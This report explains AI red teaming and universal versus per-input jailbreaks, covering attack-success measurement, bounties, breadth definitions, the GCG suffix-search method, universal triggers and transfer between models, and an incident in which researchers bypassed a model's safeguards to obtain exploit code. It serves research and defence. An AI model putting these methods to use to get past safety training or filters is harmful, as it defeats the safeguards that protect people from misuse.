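# Universal and Per-Input Attacks: What AI Red Teaming Samples

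## How red teaming tests an AI system

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. The term comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer security used it long before AI developers did. With a chatbot or an AI agent, testers write inputs, or run programs that write them, to try to draw out something the system should never produce, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of the practice as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. It also reports that the field has no consensus on how to scope, structure or assess such tests. Two companies that say they red-teamed a model may therefore have done quite different things.

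Some attacks work on only one request. A tester rewords a forbidden question until the system answers it, but that wording is useless for any other question. In a universal attack, one fixed piece of text or template works on almost any request the attacker combines it with, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each new question.

### The system under test

The core of a modern AI product is a large language model, a program that learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Before release, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which appeared two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists this safety training as one of three layers of protection, along with system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse. These classifiers are smaller AI programs that sort text into categories, roughly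 "allowed" and "forbidden". For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic adds access controls to much the same list.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filters that work in stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the reply by type of threat and blocks high-risk replies. In higher-risk uses, additional classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, and can halt a reply partway through while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

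These outer layers can stop many attacks that would get past the model itself. Anthropic found that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A red-teaming result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with the production filters off, so those scores measure only the model's own refusals.

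A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safety training or the filters around the model. The attacker takes a request that the system would refuse and changes the input so that it complies. The change may be a fictional frame around the request, a cipher, or a translation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mentions that GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little written material, because its safety training had not included them. A jailbreak does not change what the model knows. Where several layers of defense act in real time, it has to defeat them all in the same exchange, so the model must answer and no classifier may stop the request or the reply.

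Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and many jailbreaks unlock only these requests. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of harmful behaviours.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a list of goals, each of which is one harmful request or forbidden behaviour that the tester tries to make the system carry out. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, took all 520 goals from AdvBench, the list that appeared most often in the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. AdvBench includes requests for fake news and for help making bombs.

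*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack on the input as a transformation of the plain request P into a changed request P′. Leaving P unchanged is the limiting case and gives a baseline. Wan and colleagues ran two attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Refusal-direction ablation suppresses an internal pattern on which refusals depend, so it is strictly a change to the model and not to the input. They tried both attacks on two models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and collected one response for each combination of 520 goals, two attacks and two models, or 2,080 responses in total.

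A judge then reads each response and returns 1 if the attacker succeeded and 0 if not. For one attack on one model, the attack success rate is the average of these verdicts:

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

Here n is the number of goals, Pᵢ is the plain request for goal i, Rᵢ is the model's response to the attacked version of that request, and J is the judge. The judge needs both Pᵢ and Rᵢ because a response can be harmful without delivering what the attacker wanted. A human annotator found that GCG met 22 of the 520 goals on Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 on Llama-3 (5.0%).

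Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most judges are programs. Of the 76 papers, 39 used a classifier, 35 used a language model, 14 searched the response for stock refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotators, with a good deal of overlap. The choice of judge affects the measured success rate, which ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical GCG responses. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model answers a request for fake news with a spoof headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story is untrue. A search for refusal phrases finds none and records a success, but a person may well record a failure because the joke could not plausibly harm anyone.

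Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker met, not the share of attempts that worked. With fifty tries at each goal, the two figures can differ widely, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is. Developers often publish the share of attacks that failed instead. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks in a set of cybersecurity prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), so 8.5% of attempts count as successes.

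### Benchmarks, searches, campaigns and bounties

The Astra figure comes from a fixed benchmark, a set of prompts that stays the same for every model. OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts to jailbreak GPT models, then tested several generations of its models on them. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but the comparison can mislead. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8%. But OpenAI chose the prompts because they were good at beating earlier models, and it says the older models' low scores are expected. An unknown part of the gap therefore comes from how the company chose the prompts. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data. This is a sensible check, but a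 fixed set can't include attacks that nobody had thought of when it was made.

An automated search produces new attacks while the test is running. Purpura and colleagues describe the loop that most such systems share. One language model writes an attack and sends it to the target, an evaluator scores the exchange, and the attacker uses the score to revise its attempt and try again. This can take a lot of computation. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. An attacker that can try again will do better the longer it runs, so OpenAI reports results for its adaptive attackers, which hold a conversation over several turns, by the number of attempts allowed. With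 n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

In a human campaign, skilled people spend hours or weeks attacking one system, and the usual measure is how much effort it takes to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies says that one model took about ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The team had broken every model it had tried. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attacker's goals. The same model took around five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other kinds of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 1,700 hours against a newer version of Anthropic's filters, in which no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently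 drew detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Human testers are inventive in ways that programs have been slow to match. However, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that manual testing, though it finds valuable failures, explores only a small share of the possible prompts and is hard for another team to repeat. Adding more testers does not necessarily help. Purpura and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to fall back on templates, so the number of attacks grows faster than their variety.

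A public bounty invites outsiders to attack the system and rewards those who succeed. The one for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's report on the model's system card. They produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. The public attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so most were presumably quick variations or the output of scripts, and they may represent far fewer than 100,000 different ideas.

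### What the attacker can see

A closed-box attacker can only send text and read replies, as an ordinary user does. An open-box attacker has the model itself, including its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the model's likelihood of complying, and use this to choose changes that increase it. GCG finds its strings this way. Purpura and colleagues add that some attacks found with this method also work on closed models whose internals the attacker never saw.

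An attacker with open access can also take the cruder approach of editing out the model's refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight automated judges rated refusal-direction ablation 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. Both models in the experiment are small and dated, but Davies, who works with current systems, also sees much less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

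Much professional testing falls between these two positions. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms a version of Astra that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Its own testers could also read the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI argues that this kind of access makes weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an outsider. That is surely true for each hour of testing, but four firms with a deadline may not try as wide a range of attacks as everyone who will attack the model after its release. OpenAI continues to test in deployment.

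### Showing that a failure exists and estimating how common failures are

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two uses of red teaming that published results often conflate. One is as an "existence proof", which produces an example of bad behaviour, perhaps of a kind nobody had anticipated, without counting how often it occurs. The other is as a measurement, from which people conclude that one system is safer than another.

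A single success is enough to prove that an attack can work. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. None of this required knowing how often the technique worked or whether the researchers had picked it at random. The report did not establish how much the failure mattered. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

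Estimating a rate requires more than finding a failure does. Chouldechova and colleagues want an estimate to start from an explicit threat model, which states what counts as success, what distribution the goals come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. Without one, a percentage doesn't refer to any defined population. Astra's 91.5% describes prompts of the kind that OpenAI's attacker models write. OpenAI warns that scores on such prompts do not represent real traffic, and they do not represent the attempts of a determined human expert either. Someone looking for a failure should follow hunches and drop whatever looks unpromising, but someone estimating a rate has to fix the sample beforehand and count all of it.

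Neither approach can try every possible attack. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study with researchers in the field, describes one view of the work as an open-ended search across an "unbounded prompt space". Suppose that an attacker may only append twenty tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) to a request, and that the model's vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens. There are then about 10⁹⁴ possible additions to each request, compared with the 100,000 attempts made in a large bounty. Nearly all of these additions are gibberish with no effect, so the fraction tried is by itself a poor measure of the danger. It matters more whether the attacks testers try resemble the ones that would do the most damage. Because a test tries a tiny part of all possible attacks on a small set of goals, it is likely to miss some kinds of failure.

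## What makes an attack universal

The results of a red-teaming test fit into a table with one row for each attack and one column for each goal. Each cell holds a 1 if the attack achieved the goal and a 0 if it failed. Many tests leave most of the table blank. A tester who finds a wording that works for one goal and then moves on to the next goal doesn't learn whether the same wording would have worked for the others.

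Let S(a, g) stand for the entry for attack a and goal g. With m goals, the breadth of an attack is the share of 1s in its row:

breadth(a) = (1/m) × [S(a, g₁) + S(a, g₂) + … + S(a, gₘ)]

Breadth is similar to the attack success rate, but it uses the same attack for every goal in the row, while a success rate may pool results from a different attack for each goal.

An attack is universal if its breadth reaches a stated threshold on a stated set of goals. An attack that works on 60 goals out of 100 is universal at a threshold of one half but not at three quarters, and the count might be different on another hundred goals. A per-input attack is one made for a single goal. "Per-input" describes how an attack was made and "universal" describes what it does, so an attack made for one goal can turn out to be universal once somebody tries it on the others.

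### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on each of 100 goals against two systems, which makes 100,000 attack-goal pairs per system. In system A, a different attack breaks each of 90 goals. In system B, one attack breaks the same 90 goals, and the other 999 attacks fail on every goal.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cells | 90 of 100,000 | 90 of 100,000 |
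| Goals broken by at least one attack | 90% | 90% |
| Attacks that worked at least once | 90 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Breadth of the best single attack | 1% | 90% |

On both systems, 0.09% of attempts succeed and at least one attack works for 90% of the goals, so the usual headline figures are identical. But someone who wants to misuse system A has to find a new attack for every new request, while a user of system B can copy one text and keep using it. The share of attacks that ever worked is 9% for A and 0.1% for B, which on its own would make B look much safer. B's one advantage is that its developer can restore 90 refusals by blocking a single attack, provided the fix also holds against close variants.

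The rows of the full table show the difference between A and B, but a goal-by-goal search that records only which goals fell does not. To find the difference without the full table, the tester can rerun each successful attack on ten other goals picked at random. In A, the attack fails on all ten. In B, it works on about nine, since it breaks 89 of the remaining 99 goals. Even retesting all 90 of A's successes takes only 900 attempts, compared with 100,000 for the full table. Retesting measures the breadth only of attacks already found, so it can't reveal B's one good attack if the search missed it.

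Retesting can also show that an attack built for one goal works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) scores the universality of suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request, including those found by searching on only one instruction. Changing the search's objective made such suffixes 1.1 to 5 times as universal on average. For the same amount of computation, ten of these single-instruction searches regularly produced more than one suffix that beat a suffix built on many instructions at once.

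The contrast between A and B also comes up in real contests. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. Four participants got through all eight, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a clearly universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts.

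### What "targeted" means

Some writers call a per-input attack "targeted" because it is aimed at one request. The word has a different meaning in older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes C*(x) for the correct class of an input x, and C(x) for the class the model assigns. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for a similar input x′ such that C(x′) = t. An untargeted attack only needs C(x′) ≠ C*(x). If x is a photograph of a cat, an untargeted attack succeeds with any label except "cat", while a targeted one might have to produce "toaster". Some wrong answers are harder to force than others, so the paper reports results for the easiest target class, the hardest, and one picked at random.

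The target in this sense is an output, so an attack can be targeted and universal at once. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, define a universal and a non-universal kind of targeted attack. In both, the attacker adds a few tokens to a text so that the model returns a chosen label ỹ. In the non-universal kind, the tokens need to work on one text. In the universal kind, the attacker looks for the tokens t_adv that minimise an average over all the texts t in a dataset T:

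E over t in T of L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))

Here f is the model and L is a penalty that shrinks as the model comes closer to answering ỹ.

An attack can also be universal and untargeted. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern v that an attacker can add to almost any photograph to change the label that a classifier gives it. They set two conditions, where k is the classifier and μ is the distribution of natural images:

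‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from μ

The first condition keeps the pattern too faint to notice easily. The second is a universality threshold, which requires the pattern to work on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images. The pattern works on an image if it causes the model to give any wrong label.

Jailbreaks do not fit either category well. A trigger that makes a model return the same sentence for every input is universal and targeted, but it is useless to somebody who wants instructions. A universal jailbreak has to get an answer specific to each request. In this report, "targeted" means only that an attack was made for one goal.

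### Four kinds of breadth

The attack-goal table describes one system at one moment, usually with goals from a single domain such as biological weapons. An attack can succeed on every goal in the table and still fail on other systems, on later versions of the same system, or on goals from other domains.

One kind of universal attack works across domains. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The jailbreaks they assembled at random tended to be universal in only one domain, while those an expert assembled more often carried over to three or more. Davies found that developers protect some subjects much more strongly than others. An attack that overcomes the model's own refusals in every domain may therefore still fail in one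 that also has a separate filter.

Transfer, or breadth across models, is also a separate matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they worked across images and, to some extent, across classifiers. How well a pattern transferred depended on the classifier it was made for. A pattern made for VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and each of five other networks on at least 53%. One made for GoogLeNet fooled that network on 78.9% of images but the others on only 39% to 46%.

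Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a partial explanation. Suppose that a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of internal numbers that it derives from the input x, and w gives each number its weight. A second network holds the same information in a different internal arrangement, φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights w̃ = Qᵀw that compensate for the rearrangement Q. Then

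w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. When Q is a random rotation and there are 4,096 internal numbers, the best attack on the first network shifts the second's output by about 1% as much on average, and is as likely to shift it in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

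Experiments on real models, which are not rotated copies of one another, support the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", sets of 80 numerical vectors that go straight into a language model in place of text, to work across many harmful requests. The better ones succeeded on new requests to the same model but had almost no effect on other models. Suffixes made of ordinary text did transfer, though unevenly. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across 14 other models.

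Finally, an attack that works across many goals can still stop working over time. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of widely circulated ones. A new version of a model can also fix some weaknesses and leave others. Ten of their expert-built jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains, at least as many were universal on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

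In a small experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images that carried any of ten universal patterns, then ran their search again. They found a new pattern that fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. The retraining helped, but a developer who tested only the ten old patterns could have greatly overestimated how much.

### Definitions in use

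The definition behind much current testing of jailbreaks comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's filters. They define a universal jailbreak as a "(potentially automated) prompting approach" that reliably gets past safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and brings out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They have a particular person in mind, a non-expert who needs help with many steps and can't check whether the answers are right. Others define the term differently:

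| Source | What stays the same | Where it has to work | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | A faint pattern of pixels | Natural images | 1 − δ, chosen by the researchers |
| Wallace and colleagues | A short sequence of tokens | Texts in a dataset | No cut-off |
| Sharma and colleagues | A prompting approach | Queries in one domain | The "vast majority" |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | A jailbreaking strategy | Target queries in one domain | A majority |
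| Timm and colleagues | One exact combination of techniques | 72 goals in one domain | 75% |
| OpenAI | One prompt | Ten questions | All |
| Davies | A reusable "recipe" | A harmful process that takes many interactions | No figure |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes its wording to Sharma and colleagues but omits "vast" before "majority", which can change a test's result. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports from people trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In nine reports, the attack got answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and in none did it get answers to all ten. Those nine attacks count as universal jailbreaks if a bare majority of questions and half the detail are enough. None count if an attack must get answers to every question. If the answers must match the unguarded model's in detail, no report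 had more than five.

The later paper avoids some of this problem by counting attacks at two thresholds. It calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions (75%). On an older version of the filters, testers found 13 such attacks, four of which got answers to all eight.

Timm and colleagues also use a 75% threshold, but six out of eight is much weaker evidence than 54 out of 72. If an attack works on exactly half of all the questions in a domain and a tester draws eight at random, it will still succeed on six or more about 14% of the time. With 72 questions, the chance that it succeeds on at least 54 is well under one in 10,000. The number of questions also matters when an attack must succeed on all of them. That number had fallen from ten to five by April 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened. An attack that works on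 80% of possible questions has about an 11% chance of succeeding on ten random ones and a 33% chance of succeeding on five.

Questions also differ in difficulty, so the tester's choice matters. In Sharma and colleagues' campaign, only four reports answered the hardest question at the half-detail standard, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The researchers recommend choosing questions that someone planning real harm would need answered.

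How a definition groups its goals can matter as much as the percentage it requires. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reaches the threshold in at least one domain. A jailbreak that worked on 54 of the 72 explosives goals and nothing else would count as universal, although it worked on only 15% of all 360 goals. One that worked on 50 goals in each of the five domains, or 69% of the total, would not count. The rule makes sense if the concern is a bomb-maker, who has no use for help with viruses, but it can rank two attacks in the wrong order of general strength.

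OpenAI also requires the prompt to work from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. An attack that depends on a long earlier conversation could meet Sharma and colleagues' criteria but win no reward from OpenAI.

Davies comes closest to describing the harm itself. His "recipe" has to keep producing accurate information through a process with many steps, which is a demanding standard. If an attack has the same independent chance of working on each of ten steps, an attack with 75% breadth gets the user through all ten about 6% of the time, and one with 95% breadth does so about 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that even partial protection greatly reduces the help available for long processes. They call the model illustrative, and it probably overstates the attacker's difficulty, since an attacker might find a missing step in a textbook or get it with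 a second jailbreak.

The accuracy of the answers matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attack like this could get past the filters on every goal and still be a poor recipe because many of the answers are wrong. Timm and colleagues do not directly check whether the answers they collect are accurate. They point to recent research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable. If that holds, this gap between the definitions will matter less.

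### Templates, searches and repeated asking

All these definitions assume that a tester can tell when the same attack has been used twice. This is easy with a fixed suffix, but many jailbreaks change with the request. For example, a language model might rewrite the characters and setting of a fictional frame to suit each goal, so that no two prompts are alike. It is still reasonable to give the frame a single row in the table, provided that somebody could write down the rewriting rule before seeing the goals and apply it without looking at the target's replies. A cipher is the clearest case, since the coded text is different for every request but the rule never changes. Timm and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat a one-pass rewrite by a language model as a static attack, and a method that keeps adjusting to the target's responses as a dynamic one.

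*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that also take in images or sound, describes universal triggers as "master keys" that attackers can reuse with minimal adaptation. It is not obvious how much adaptation counts as minimal. Anthropic called one entry in its public contest borderline. It got answers to all eight questions, but the participant had to change it substantially for some of them and supply parts of the answer for the last one. Sharma and colleagues have a non-expert in mind, so it is hard to see how an attack could count as universal if the user must already know part of the answer.

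Suppose that one program found all 90 of the attacks that worked on system A by running a fresh search for each goal. Each string it produced works on only one goal, but the program broke 90% of the goals. If the table's rows stood for programs instead of strings, A would have a row as full as B's. Anyone who claims universality should therefore specify whether they mean a universal string, which works unchanged on many goals, or a universal procedure, which finds a working attack for each of many goals. A rewriting rule that ignores the target's replies lies between the two, but is more like a string because it needs no new search.

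The distinction matters because the two kinds of attack take different amounts of effort. Suppose finding a universal string takes 5,000 attempts and each use takes one more, while a per-input search takes 1,000 attempts for every goal. For three goals, searching takes fewer attempts than using a universal string (3,000 versus 5,003), but for twenty goals it takes far more (20,000 versus 5,020). A universal string is also easy to share. Wallace and colleagues point out that anyone can use one without access to the model's internals, whereas a search has to be run against the target, or against a similar model in the hope that the result transfers. Searching against a guarded product may set off its filters repeatedly, and Anthropic says it could monitor and investigate users who do that.

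A search procedure lasts longer than the strings it finds, though, because blocking one string doesn't stop the program from finding another. The retrained image network shows how quickly it can do so. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could get a new pattern by shuffling the order of the images in their search, and the patterns had little in common with one another. A developer has to run the search again to know whether a repair worked.

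The simplest procedure is to repeat the same request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 97 times in 100 may comply the other three times. If every goal has this 3% chance and the tries are independent, 100 tries at each goal break about 95% of them. A tester who counts a goal as broken after one success would have to call repetition universal at almost any threshold in use.

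Repeating a request leaves the input unchanged, so it isn't an attack in the sense used here, although the procedure is universal and a model that gives in to it has a real weakness. It belongs in its own row of the table as a baseline, with the same number of tries per cell as every other row. An elaborate jailbreak that breaks 95% of the goals in 100 tries adds nothing if repeating the plain request breaks as many. Timm and colleagues ran such a check without jailbreaks, and the models refused nearly all of the requests.

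The 3% also has to hold for each goal separately. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half, the average is still 3%, but 100 attempts per goal will achieve almost every goal in the first half and none in the second. The breadth is then about 50% instead of 95%, so the average success rate per attempt isn't enough to determine breadth.

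## Universal triggers and adversarial suffixes

Universal attacks on language models grew out of 2016 work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found universal attacks that add faint patterns to photographs. Attacks on language models add short pieces of text instead.

### From pixels to words

To find a universal pattern, a program goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern fools the network on a photograph, the program moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would make the network put the photograph in another class, adds this change to the pattern, and trims the result to keep it faint. It makes several passes through the set, until the pattern fools the network on a large enough share of the photographs.

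The patterns fooled six networks between 78% and 94% of the time on 50,000 photographs not used in the search, at most two percentage points less often than on the photographs used in it. The search normally used 10,000 photographs, but a pattern built from only 500 still fooled one network on more than 30% of new ones. Since the photographs belonged to 1,000 classes, those 500 included no examples from at least half of the classes.

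Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to geometry. A network divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and the boundaries near different photographs seem to run in related directions. A change that moves one photograph across a boundary therefore tends to move others across too. The network assigned most of the altered photographs to a few labels, whose regions may be unusually large.

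Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so Wallace and colleagues searched for whole tokens to add. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In their best-known result, which covers only examples where the second sentence does follow, adding one word to the start of that sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Where the second sentence contradicts the first, the best trigger words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

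The difference makes sense because the triggers exploited shortcuts that the models had learned from biases in their training data, rather than a backdoor that somebody had planted during training. The most effective word, a negative one, made one model label 99.43% of the "follows" examples as contradictions. The model was apparently treating negative words as a sign of contradiction, whatever the sentences said. Because a shortcut like this applies to every input, one word can exploit it almost everywhere, but the word does little harm where the shortcut happens to give the right answer.

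The triggers also worked on other models, though not reliably. Wallace and colleagues built their inference triggers using two models, and a third model they had held out lost the most accuracy on the "follows" examples. In a reading task, one trigger made the original model give the attacker's chosen answer to 31.6% of "why" questions, and a more advanced model to 49.7%. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded on 48.3% of them with the first model but only 4.2% with the second.

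### How GCG rewards breadth

These models had no safety training to overcome. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of search to models that refuse harmful requests, using a method called GCG.

A search needs a score that improves as it gets closer to success. Zou and colleagues could have scored how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful answer, but many different answers would serve an attacker equally well, and each would fit only one request. They scored the opening of the reply instead. For a request x and a suffix s, the loss is

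L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s)

where y is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, and p is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. The loss falls towards zero as this opening becomes certain. The bet is that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and answer. Restating the request matters because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

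To find a universal suffix, the search adds up the losses for m different requests:

L(x₁, s) + L(x₂, s) + … + L(xₘ, s)

Suppose there are 25 requests. Suffix A gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9 on one request and 0.001 on each of the others, while suffix B gives it a probability of 0.3 on all of them. A search on the first request alone selects A, whose loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is 0.1, against 1.2 for B. A search over all 25 requests selects B, because A's total loss is about 166 and B's is about 30. The logarithm adds a large loss for each probability near zero, so one excellent result can't compensate for 24 failures.

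The sum includes only the losses for the 25 requests used in the search. But a suffix has only a few tokens, which leaves little room for a separate trick for each request. The easiest way to lower all the losses at once is to exploit something the requests have in common. At the least, they are all requests the model would normally refuse, which is also true of the next one an attacker thinks of.

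### The results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested this on two open models. They first ran a separate search for each of 100 goals, then ran one search over 25 goals and tried the resulting suffix on 100 others.

| Model | A separate suffix for each goal | One suffix, on the 25 goals used in the search | The same suffix, on 100 held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 88% | 84% |

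On Llama-2, the universal suffix succeeded more often on goals it was not optimized for than the per-input suffixes did on the goals they were optimized for. It also took less compute, since a search over 25 goals takes about as much as 25 single-goal searches, and the per-input approach needed 100. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success. Wan and colleagues' annotator judged GCG successful on far fewer goals on the same Llama-2 model.

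A tester's results also depend heavily on how well the search works. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs from GCG mainly in changing one preselected position at a time, produced a suffix that worked on 35% of the held-out goals on Llama-2. Two other methods scored 0% and 1%. A tester with only those two methods would have found almost no sign of a weakness that covered most of the goals.

Zou and colleagues then took suffixes made on Vicuna and a second open model, Guanaco, and tried them on commercial systems with 388 new goals. Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results are more mixed:

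| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best suffix from one search | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The headline figures come from the bottom row, which gives results for an attacker who tries up to four suffixes on each goal. No single suffix worked on as many goals. At a threshold of 75%, only the joined suffix would count as universal, and only on GPT-3.5. Joining the suffixes made the attack less successful on GPT-4, because the model often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification. The low figure for Claude is for Claude 2, while Claude 1 was about as vulnerable as GPT-4.

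Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's output. They also found that success on commercial models rose during the first half of one search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models was still going down, because the search had started to exploit quirks of those open models.

### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged these results in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, whose title uses "universal" to mean working across models. They repeated the searches with the combinations of open models that had produced the best transfer, then tried the triggers on 13 open models. They measured how much a trigger raised the success rate above that of the plain request, so that an attack got no credit for answers the model would have given anyway.

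The triggers worked on some models, but for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average increase in success rate was zero. Meade and colleagues also had little success when they searched for triggers directly on the resistant models. Three triggers made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of four points. Triggers made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

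Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each model learned to refuse. The Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models had undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones. More vulnerable models had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good responses. However, the models differ in many other ways, and at least one without preference optimisation, OpenChat-3.5, also resisted the transferred triggers.

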